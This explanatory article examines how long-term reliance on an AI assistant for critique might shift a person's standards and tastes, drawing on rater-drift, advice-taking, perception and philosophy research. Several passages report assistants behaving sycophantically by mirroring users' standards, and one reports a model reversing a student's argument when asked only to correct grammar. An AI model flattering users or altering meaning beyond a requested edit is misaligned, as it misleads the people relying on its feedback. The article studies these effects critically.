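# How Years of Feedback from One AI Assistant May Change a Person's Judgment

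## What drift in judgment means and how it can be measured

Many people now ask an AI assistant, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to criticize their work, such as essays, business plans, job applications, and code. Drift in judgment is a lasting change, built up over many such exchanges, in what a person likes or in how good something must be before they call it good. The term is neutral, since judgment can improve as it drifts.

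Suppose a writer shows every draft to the same AI assistant before anyone else reads it. She accepts some of its comments, rejects others and makes the changes herself. After five years, her judgment has changed. This could mean that her taste has moved closer to that of the assistant's other users. Her standards may also have shifted, so that she now throws away pages she would once have kept, or the reverse. Or she may have become worse at telling whether a page is good before she consults the assistant.

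These are separate claims, and any of them can be true while the other two are false. A simple model of how somebody scores a piece of work shows why:

score = leniency + (weight on originality × originality) + (weight on clarity × clarity) + … + error

Leniency is the person's overall generosity. The weights are how much the person cares about each quality. The error is whatever makes the same person score the same page differently on another day. Standards shift when a person's leniency changes, so that a page has to be better, or can be worse, to earn the same score. Tastes become more alike, which researchers call homogenization, when different people's weights move closer together. Independent evaluation, meaning judgment without seeing the assistant's opinion, weakens when the error in such judgments grows.

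A writer who becomes a point stricter about everything has changed her standards without coming to share anyone's taste. If two writers come to weigh originality against clarity in the same way, while each stays as generous overall as before, their tastes have converged but their standards have not changed. A writer can also lose the ability to tell whether a page has the qualities she wants, even if she wants the same ones she did five years ago.

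### Change in one person and convergence between people

Evidence about populations is the easiest to collect, but it can mislead about how individuals change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced how people's use of chatbots changed over time, both across all users and within each user's history. Individuals changed comparatively little, and the larger trends came mostly from new users with different habits. Similarly, an editor might see manuscripts growing more alike because different writers have started to submit, even if no writer's taste has changed.

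People can also converge without any AI. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how strictly a group of essay raters marked in five successive periods, while group leaders received feedback and passed it on. The raters' strictness drifted towards the mean.

Text the assistant wrote can also be mistaken for a change in the writer's judgment. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of their own writing with revisions by language models, using a semantic embedding space, a numerical map on which texts with similar meanings lie close together. People's edits moved texts a short way in many different directions, while the models' edits were larger and pulled texts towards a shared style. If a writer pastes in an assistant's sentences, her published work will therefore look more like other people's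 whether or not her taste has changed. By contrast, the writer who received five years of comments typed every change herself, so any convergence in her prose came through her decisions about which comments to accept.

### When a change is learning and when it is a loss

People usually ask for criticism because they want their judgment to change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety research neglects harms that build up through everyday use of AI, but concedes that not every change in a user is evidence of harm. Anyone who alleges harm must name the adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI. Which outcomes could count as adverse depends on the kind of question the person is judging.

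Where there is a right answer, or an agreed stand-in for one, accuracy shows whether drift has made judgment better or worse. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report, examines markers of a national writing test for schoolchildren. An expert panel had set "true" marks for a number of check scripts. On the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 of a mark too severe on average, and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, the new markers had become about half a mark more lenient and the experienced markers about a quarter. Both groups had drifted closer to the panel's marks, so their drift was also learning. These markers knew that someone was checking their work and that they could lose the job for marking poorly, so ordinary marking may not improve in the same way.

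Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a person has learned to judge or is copying the assistant. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a claim about a sports drink that rests on a trial too weak to support it. Someone can correctly answer that the evidence is insufficient by repeating the assistant's verdict, without reading the evidence. The paper proposes measuring "delayed unaided judgment". Months after practice, and without the assistant, the person must accept, reject or withhold judgment on new claims about topics they never practised. The equivalent for the writer would be to judge a flawed page in a genre the assistant has never discussed with her. If she can explain what is wrong with it, and the explanation holds up, she has learned the standard herself and not just how to predict what the assistant would dislike.

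Much of what a writer judges has no right answer, so nobody can call it a loss when one poet comes to prefer short lines. But if ten thousand poets come to prefer them because they all consulted the same critic, readers have fewer kinds of poem to choose from, even though each poet may be content and may defend the preference well. Detecting this change requires measuring variety across people, because no test of a single poet would reveal it. Less variety is welcome in how people word the instructions on a medicine bottle, but probably not in their views of what makes a good novel.

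### Examiners drift without AI

Research on exam marking gives good reason to doubt that the writer's judgment would have stayed the same for five years without the assistant. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, call a change over time in how strictly someone marks "rater severity drift". Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, notes that some raters stay equally strict while others gradually become stricter or more lenient.

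In a 2005 review of research on marking, Meadows and Billington describe a study at California State University in which the organizers slipped two essays into a huge pile and had the same readers score them twice, a year apart, on a six-point scale where 4 was the lowest pass. The readers gave the same score both times in only 20 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent, the two scores differed by more than two points.

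Strictly speaking, this is inconsistency rather than drift, because scores can vary at random without changing a reader's average. But the same review also covers studies in which severity changed. Of 16 examiners who marked writing over seven days, ten were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Among people who judged school drama performances over a month, enthusiasts changed nearly twice as much as experts, and novices nearly twice as much as enthusiasts.

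When examiners' scores change over a session, the cause may be a change in the candidates rather than in the examiners. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) could rule this out. It used data from a clinical exam for medical students in which some examiners scored a filmed performance early in their session and others scored the same film late. The average score was 19.9 for early viewings and 18.6 for late ones, on a scale from 6 to 27. The effect was small, however, and the full set of scores from the exam showed no such trend. Earlier studies of similar exams found that examiners grew more lenient in one place and stricter in another.

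Drift within a session may be little more than fatigue. Evidence over years bears more closely on the writer:

- In *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, researchers compared the strictness of 749 examiners of British physicians in 2000–2001 and in 2001–2004. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean perfect stability. It rose to 0.60 for the 157 who had examined the most candidates, so part of the apparent instability came from thin data.
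- Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, analysed a Finnish speaking exam from 2009 to 2019, with 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. The choice of lead examiner and the switch between on-site and remote rating could also influence how they marked.
- *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters were not stable from one year to the next, but the group became steadier when its membership stayed the same.

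Meadows and Billington, however, also cite a study in which judges mostly kept their personal level of leniency for ten years, and they call the research as a whole contradictory. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes drift in mixed directions across three yearly rounds of a large American test. The drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales more than 400 points wide. The company's business is scoring tests and its own staff did the research, but the result is plausible because individual drifts can largely cancel out when many trained raters mark against expert benchmarks. A writer judging her own drafts alone has no such benchmarks, and her standards could move in either direction for reasons unrelated to AI.

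Testing organizations check for drift with trend scoring, in which they have raters rescore a selection of old answers and compare the new scores with the originals. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the selection can make raters appear to drift when they haven't. If raters were so erratic that every old answer had an even chance of getting a 1 or a 2 the second time, the new average would be 1.5. If 90 of 100 selected answers had originally received a 2, the average would fall by 0.4 and the raters would seem stricter. If 80 had originally received a 1, it would rise by 0.3 and they would seem more lenient. The writer would make the same mistake if she reread only her old favourites, found them disappointing and concluded that her standards had risen. A fixed reference set, a collection of works that a person judges again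 at intervals, therefore needs weak and middling pieces as well as good ones.

### A test with scientific ideas

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a repeated item in research on AI. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was a control from a published paper close to the participant's field, and participants weren't told it would appear both times. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

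After the first wave, the team tuned an AI evaluator to the ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second wave. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher, which a study would normally report as an improvement. But the score for the control idea, which was identical in both waves, rose by 0.44. When the team subtracted each participant's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas, the difference was −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

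The study provides weaker evidence that the experts' standards rose or fell than its title suggests. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant (P = 0.121; 95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The study provides better evidence that the experts marked inconsistently. The test–retest reliability of the overall mark was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and one person's mark would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed. This inconsistency also makes the correction for drift imprecise, because the correction uses only one control idea per participant. The confidence interval for the corrected result, from −0.77 to 0.45, includes the original gain of 0.29, so allowing for drift leaves the improvement unproven but does not rule it out.

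The team also fitted a model of the kind described above, with a weight for each of the eight qualities, and found no significant change in the weights. Any change over those weeks was in the participants' leniency, not their priorities. Nobody in this study received critique from an AI, but participants did read AI-generated ideas in both waves, and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that those ideas affected how the human-written one looked to them. The exam research is therefore cleaner evidence of drift without any AI.

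### What a convincing study needs

To learn what five years of critique did to the writer, a researcher would need a long record of how she judged before she started. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) analysed 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Writing changed more between the three years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it than in any earlier comparison of the same kind. But the recent year-to-year changes were among the smallest on record, and the paper interprets the difference as the tail of a long trend. With only a few years of data, it would have looked like a sudden break.

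The study also needs a comparison group, since standards move anyway, and the choice of group changes the answer. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets this out for people who check factual claims with AI help, and separates two quantities:

- Epistemic Transfer Effect = later unaided accuracy after practice with AI − later unaided accuracy after some other activity
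- Tool-Removal Cost = present accuracy with the AI − present accuracy without it

Suppose that people later score 70 per cent alone after practising with AI, 70 per cent after practising without it, and 60 per cent after no practice. The transfer effect is zero compared with ordinary practice and plus ten points compared with no practice. For the writer, the alternatives might be five years with a human editor or five years of writing alone, and the assistant could look harmful compared with one and helpful compared with the other. A large Tool-Removal Cost would not show that she had lost anything, because it might mean only that the assistant is very good.

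People must take the tests without AI help and on new work, and some tests must come long after the last session. Little research does this. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, observes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. The longer ones mainly track whether people trust and rely on the AI appropriately, rather than whether they can still reason without it. Even Trattner's protocol suggests a first delayed test after 7 to 14 days, with the caveat that a test after one week cannot establish effects over months.

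Existing studies each have some of these features. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found poorer unaided performance after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, which is too short to show what happens over years. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three kinds of AI adviser or to no AI, and surveyed them before and after three weeks. It measured how people felt about advice and company but did not test how well they judged alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani and colleagues, 2025) tested people alone on new items over four weeks. Accuracy just after AI use had fallen by 15.3 percentage points by the last week, but the study had no comparison group, so the cause could be the AI or simply boredom.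 The longest study of individuals that Trattner reviews is a 30-month panel of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which compares students who took up AI at different times.

| Study | Baseline before use | Comparison group | Unaided test | Years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | Random assignment stands in for it | Yes | Yes, at once | No |
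| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rani and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese student panel | Yes | Partly, through differing start dates | Yes, closed-book exams | Two and a half |
| *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* | Yes, four decades | No | No | Yes, for a field and not for a person |

None of these follows people who use an assistant as a critic for years. Chess and Go have long records of play and engines that can grade each move, but we can learn little about taste from them. In a five-year trial, the writer's "same assistant" would probably be a succession of different models under one name, so the researchers would have to record which version she used and when. They would also need other writers, for comparison, who were willing to avoid AI for five years. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*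 reports that more than a billion people now use language models every week, so such writers are getting harder to find, and those who volunteer may have had unusual tastes to begin with.

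## Theories of how repeated advice changes a person's standards

Nobody has run that trial, but theories of advice, perception and learning make different predictions about its results. They sometimes differ even on whether the writer would end up stricter or more lenient.

### A simple model of repeated advice

Since the 1950s, researchers have used mathematics to describe how people change one another's opinions. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Under fairly general conditions, everyone ends up agreeing. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) treats DeGroot's model as the limiting case of a broader one, in which the circumstances that shaped people's first opinions keep influencing them in every later round. Opinions in a group can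 therefore stop changing while people still disagree.

A version for one writer and one assistant fits on a line. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(m − x(t)) + b(h − x(t))

Here x(t) is the writer's standard after t critiques, measured as the mark out of 10 a page must earn before she keeps it. The assistant's standard is m. Her other influences, such as friends, teachers and favourite books, pull her standard towards h. With each critique, her standard moves a fraction a of the way to m and a fraction b of the way to h.

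She stops moving when the two pulls cancel out, which happens when a(m − x) + b(h − x) = 0. Solving for x gives the resting point:

x = (am + bh) / (a + b)

This is an average of m and h in which the stronger pull counts for more.

Suppose that a = 0.02, b = 0.01, m = 8 and h = 3, and that the writer starts at 3. The first critique moves her 0.1 points, to 3.1. Her resting point is about 6.3, and each critique closes 3 per cent of the remaining distance to it. She is halfway there after 23 critiques and reaches about 6.2 after 100. She would probably not notice this shift of 3.2 points, because it is smaller than the 4.4 points needed to stand out from one person's inconsistency in the Duke study.

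A second writer has more demanding friends (h = 7) and starts at 7. She settles at about 7.7. The two writers began 4 points apart and end 1.3 apart, so a third of the original gap remains. In general, the share that remains is b/(a + b). If b = 0, as in DeGroot's model, no gap remains, because everyone who keeps consulting the assistant ends up at 8. A weaker pull only means that they take longer to get there.

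Friedkin and Johnsen derive a case much like this one, in which one party influences another but never changes its own position. The total change is a constant proportion of the original disagreement, two thirds in this example. That proportion depends on the ratio of a to b. If both doubled, the writer would reach the same resting point in about half as many critiques.

The gap between the two writers also depends on h staying fixed. If each writer's only other influence is the other writer, nothing keeps either of them away from 8, and both end up there. The same could happen to a circle of friends who all consult one assistant. Each of them would seem to have plenty of human influence, but their friends' standards would be drifting too.

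### When the assistant mirrors its user

In the model so far, the assistant applies the same standard to everyone. In practice, assistants also tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. Suppose the assistant instead applies a weighted average of the user's current standard (weight k) and its own (weight 1 − k). Its pull then shrinks from a(m − x) to a(1 − k)(m − x), which is zero when k = 1. With k = 0.5, the first writer settles at 5.5 and the second at 7.5, so half the original gap remains instead of a third.

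Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that an assistant with a memory can entrench its user's existing beliefs through a combination of two effects. The assistant's replies depend partly on the user's earlier conversations, so they are likely to fit what the user already believes. People also seek out information that confirms their beliefs and ignore information that doesn't.

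This can happen in the model too. Suppose the assistant keeps applying the standard that the first writer held when she signed up, which was 3, and she then joins a demanding workshop, which raises h to 7. Without the assistant, she would end up at 7. With it, she settles at (0.02 × 3 + 0.01 × 7)/0.03, or about 4.3. The assistant has kept her close to her old taste despite the influence of the people around her.

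Heavy use of an assistant could therefore make people more alike or reinforce their differences, depending on how closely it adapts to each person's preferences. The effect may vary from one quality to another, since an assistant might accept a user's preference for bleak endings but criticize every long sentence.

### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists have measured something close to the fraction a. They ask a person for an estimate, show them someone else's, and then let them revise:

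weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) repeated the test with 30 students, who estimated the dates of 15 historical events and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The advice came from other students' guesses, and its average weight was 0.27. At that weight, a student who first dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, and then saw an adviser's guess of 1830, would change the answer to about 1885.

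Yaniv's figure of 0.27 is how far people moved on the question in front of them, whereas a is how far a critique moves the standard the writer brings to her next page. Using 0.27 for a would therefore be a mistake. If the whole shift carried over, she would go from 3 to about 7.6 in ten critiques. But she might accept the assistant's opinion of one paragraph and read the next as she would have before. Yaniv's experiment did not test for this carry-over, so the value of a remains a guess.

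The experiments give reason to doubt that a is constant. Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion, and that people who knew more about the subject discounted it more. Novices would then drift faster than experts, and people who nearly agreed with the assistant would drift faster than people who didn't. The writer who started at 7 might come to agree fully with the assistant while the one who started at 3 hardly moved, widening the gap between them.

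Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not the reasons behind the adviser's. The students in his research saw only the date an adviser gave, without any reasons. An assistant can explain its criticism at whatever length the writer likes, which might make the writer discount it much less. But Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain. A few absurd comments early on could leave an assistant with little influence, however good its later comments were.

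### When bad pages become rare

In the model, the writer only moves towards somebody's standard. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people's standards can also shift without exposure to anyone else's. Participants looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and judged whether each was blue. After the first 200, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier classed as not blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed.

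Another of their experiments more closely resembles the writer's situation. Participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If the assistant helps the writer remove clumsy paragraphs before she rereads a draft, she sees fewer bad paragraphs, and some that she would once have accepted begin to look bad. Her standard rises, even if the assistant's own standard is low. Levari and colleagues do not regard every such change as a mistake. When yellow bananas are scarce, a shopper should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a radiologist should not start to count harmless spots as tumours because tumours are scarce. The writer may be reasonably aiming higher now that her prose is cleaner, or she may be discarding good pages.

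Feedback can reverse the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target, for example in medical images or simulated baggage. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, and more reluctant still if they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people come to expect no target when nearly every trial confirms that there was none. By the same logic, an assistant that kept agreeing with the writer that her pages were fine could make her slower to find fault with them.

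The parallel is loose because these people were learning whether they had found a real target, while an assistant's view of a paragraph is only another opinion. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that journals published striking results and left out less striking ones.

The effect that Levari and colleagues found also does not appear in every study. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices who were looking for cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, feedback made both groups more cautious when these cells were rare, but neither group changed significantly without feedback.

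Across the search studies, the rarity of targets changed how readily people reported one, but had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from everything else. In the scoring model, this is a change in leniency rather than error. A writer whose standards had shifted in this way would still rank her pages in the same order, but would keep more or fewer of them.

### Liking what is familiar

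People also tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) tested it with Impressionist paintings in a psychology course at Cornell. He used 51 pairs of paintings, each by the same artist and similar in style and subject. One painting in each pair appeared more often in books in Cornell's libraries. Over 21 lectures, he showed students the less reproduced painting four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment.

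Later, 116 students saw the pairs side by side and chose the painting they liked better. They preferred the more often reproduced one 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent in an earlier class that had not seen the slides. Cutting did not assign students to the two classes at random, so other differences between the classes could have contributed. Still, 9 percentage points is a large change for a few seconds of viewing 12 to 84 days before the test.

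In one of Cutting's earlier experiments, students recognized fewer than 3 per cent of the paintings but still tended to prefer the ones reproduced more often. People may therefore be unable to say where a preference came from. An assistant exposes a writer to its style through both its example sentences and its comments, so she could grow fonder of that style even if she rejected every suggestion.

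The writer might also grow sick of the assistant's prose. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, a group of philosophers doubted Cutting's conclusion because he had used only good paintings. Aaron Meskin and three colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in 2013 with good and bad art. According to Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms*, the paintings included work by John Everett Millais, a celebrated Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, who painted sentimental cottages for a mass market. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them more often. Repeated viewing may give people time to notice a picture's faults as well as its strengths. If so, five years of reading the assistant's prose would draw the writer towards its style only if the style were good.

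### Depending on constant feedback

The guidance hypothesis is about whether people can apply any standard by themselves, while the theories above are about where their standard ends up. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed it in 1984, in a review of research on how people learn movements. According to the hypothesis, feedback after every attempt guides learners to the right movement, so they do well during practice. But they come to rely on the feedback instead of learning to detect their own errors, and they do worse when it stops.

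Researchers test this hypothesis by giving one group feedback after every attempt and another group feedback after only some attempts. Both groups then perform without feedback. If the hypothesis is right, the group that received less feedback should do better in this final test. A 2022 meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues casts doubt on that prediction, so the hypothesis is best treated as unproven.

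For the writer, the hypothesis concerns the unease she feels when she rereads a weak page. If the assistant always critiques the page first, she doesn't need to notice that unease or work out its cause. After five years, her taste might be intact but her ability to evaluate her work independently might be weaker. Much would depend on whether she decides what is wrong with a page before she asks the assistant, because she would then still be practising that skill.

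The comparison with motor learning is imperfect. Someone throwing darts learns how far each throw missed, but a critique gives no such measurement for a paragraph. A critique can also contain an explanation, which the writer can use on later pages. Constant critique might therefore do less harm than constant feedback on a throw, or no harm at all.

### Adopting someone else's measure

Philosophers have asked when a borrowed standard becomes a person's own, and what is wrong with that. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a couple on holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera with a friend because they would get too few steps on their fitness trackers. In value capture, as Nguyen defines it, a person has rich or still unformed values, their surroundings offer a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it. His main example is a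 magazine's ranking of American law schools. Before the ranking, applicants often had to ask what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most just wanted to get into the "best" school according to the ranking.

Nguyen's main examples are measures that large institutions produce, but in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) he also includes technologies. An assistant that marks every draft out of 10 is an obvious candidate, because the writer who started out wanting to unsettle her readers could begin aiming for a high mark instead.

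A writer can pay attention to the mark without being captured by it. Nguyen exempts people who use a measure as a stand-in for what they care about, check now and then that it is serving them, and drop it if it isn't. He also exempts ordinary teaching. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly the same things in it as she did. An assistant that discusses a story in detail, and changes its approach when the writer disagrees, is more like that friend than like a step counter. Nguyen's main objection to capture is that people flourish when they adjust their values in light of their own experience, and they don't adjust captured values. This objection applies much more strongly to scores than to conversation.

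He also describes a subtler form, application capture, in which people describe their values in the same words as before but use an outside measure to judge whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth but judge each paper by its citation count. Similarly, the writer may still say that she prizes strangeness, but consider a story strange enough once the assistant approves of it. She would answer a questionnaire about her values as she did five years earlier, so the change would show only in how she chose between pages.

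Guingrich and colleagues describe a related process they call belief offloading. A person has offloaded a belief if they hold it because of what an AI system produced, act on it, and continue to be guided by it. The writer might adopt the assistant's view that adverbs are weak, start cutting them, and months later think less of a novelist she used to love. Guingrich and colleagues expect a new belief to cause the largest changes of this kind when it is closely connected to many others. By contrast, someone who asks a system to collect the arguments for and against adverbs, then decides for themselves, has only delegated some research.

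The paper is conceptual, and its definition is hard to test. It first requires a belief to meet all three conditions, but later allows that a belief may qualify before it has lasted. It also counts beliefs that a person maintains because the system keeps affirming them. Such a belief should weaken without the assistant, whereas one that the person has fully absorbed should survive. Unless researchers decide beforehand which kind of belief they are looking for, they could interpret either result of a test without the assistant as evidence of offloading.

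### What each theory predicts for an unaided test

Suppose the first writer gets one critique a week for two years and then stops using the assistant. She judges a reference set of pages alone, immediately after stopping and again a year later. In the model, her standard is about 6.2 at the first test. With only her other influences acting on her, it falls back to about 4.9 by the second. If she had no other influences (b = 0), her standard would be 7.4 at both tests. The table includes the other theories for comparison. Where a theory makes no prediction of its own, the table gives the most natural reading of it.

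| Theory | Her standard at the first test | Her ability to tell good pages from bad | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated advice, with other influences | Closer to the assistant's | Unchanged | Partly back to where it was |
| Repeated advice, with no other influences | Closer to the assistant's | Unchanged | The same as at the first test |
| Mirroring | Close to her old standard | Unchanged | Wherever her other influences pull it |
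| Rarity of bad pages | Stricter, or more lenient if the assistant kept confirming that pages were fine | Unchanged | Depends on how many bad pages she has seen since |
| Mere exposure | Closer to the assistant's style if the style is good, further away if it is bad | No prediction | Unclear, though exposure can matter for weeks |
| Guidance hypothesis | No particular direction | Worse | Unclear |
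| Value capture | Closer to the assistant's measure | No prediction | The same, unless she has rethought it |
| Belief offloading | Closer to the assistant's | No prediction | The same if she has absorbed the belief, weaker if it needed affirming |

Studying a writer whose assistant is stricter than she is reveals little about which theory is right, because the advice model and the theory that she is reacting to the rarity of bad pages both predict that she will become stricter. A better test would use a lenient assistant that is still good at removing clumsy paragraphs, because she would become more lenient if she moved towards the assistant's standards but stricter if she were reacting to the rarity of bad pages.

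The theories also differ on whether users' judgments will become more alike. Under the advice model, users of the same assistant should give increasingly similar marks to the same pages. Under the guidance hypothesis, each user's marks should become more erratic, which would make users agree less. Both effects could occur at once and offset each other, so a study that measured only how well users agreed might find no change. Researchers would have to ask each person to judge some pages twice to see both effects.

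Taking the test can also change the standard it is meant to measure. If the writer now rarely sees bad pages, a reference set with many weak ones might return her to her old standard while she works through it. Her most recent session with the assistant can also affect the result. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study in which people judged images of skin lesions, found that the feedback people received on one set of images affected their decisions about the next. A test taken right after a critique could therefore pick up an effect that would have disappeared by the next morning.

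Companies may provide a better test by accident when they update an assistant. Guingrich and colleagues note that most people who use chatbots rely on one of a few systems, so an update to one of them could shift many users' beliefs in the same direction. If an update lowered the assistant's standard from 8 to 6, the standards of both writers in the model would eventually settle 1.3 points lower. The guidance hypothesis predicts no such shift, and an assistant that only mirrors its users wouldn't cause one. Researchers could look for the shift if they had users' unaided judgments of the same pages from before and after the update, and the same judgments from people who used a different assistant.

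## Tests of assistants as critics

If users drift towards their assistant's standard, the direction of the drift depends on that standard. Researchers can measure the standard without waiting five years, by having language models and people judge the same work and comparing the results. Most of the evidence comes from peer review, in which scientists criticize and score one another's papers, because ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, makes its reviews public. There is less evidence about fiction and other matters of taste.

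### Rewriting and advice

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 chosen at random could use a chatbot however they liked, and about half of them let it write much of the essay. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 per cent more common among these heavy users than among the 45 people who had no chatbot. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

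The other 28 people with access used the chatbot only for information or advice, or barely used it, and their essays resembled those of the group without one. This is reassuring for the writer, who asks only for criticism. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the people who let it write may have had no firm opinion about money to begin with.

The study's comparison of human and model revisions, mentioned earlier, used essays about self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after comments from a human expert, and the researchers gave three language models the same drafts and comments. All three models pulled the essays towards a shared style, in a region of the embedding space where no student's essay was. The pull remained even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that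 America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

A model that makes such changes when editing may also recommend them when commenting, but this part of the study tested only editing.

### What model reviewers reward

The last part of the study, which does concern criticism, used about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had one review by a person and another that detection software classed as entirely model-written. The model-written reviews were 136 per cent more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work and 84 per cent more likely to discuss whether it would work at a larger scale. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to criticize a paper's clarity and 32 per cent more likely to comment on its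 relevance. In the scoring model, these are differences in weights. The model-written reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The abstract describes this gap of 0.3 as a full point.

Model reviewers can tell weak papers from good ones more easily than good ones from outstanding ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested models from three companies on 300 ICLR papers. All three scored accepted papers above rejected ones. But none scored papers the conference selected for talks above those it accepted only as posters, though the human reviewers did.

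*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found a similar weakness in some newer models. Guo had 20 models rate papers from 1 to 4 and estimate where each would rank among all submissions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or 2 to 16 of 20 award-winning papers it did not recognize, and its median estimate placed them no higher than ordinary submissions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better, placing award winners at the 77th percentile and ordinary submissions at the 58th. A writer who learned her standards from a critic like Sol might learn to avoid bad writing without learning to recognize brilliant writing.

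Whether a model shares human taste also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 for five crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Users who drifted towards this model's standard would move towards the experts' taste, which may differ from their own readers' taste.

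### How similar different models are

A writer who dislikes one assistant's taste can switch to another, but the second may differ less than she hopes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. On average, answers from different models were 71 to 82 per cent similar, as measured by embeddings. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

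Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 similarity threshold used in the original study. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains unexplained. In a repeat with 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of answers still compared time to a river. However, neither team collected answers from people, who may also favour that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so users can reduce the similarity themselves.

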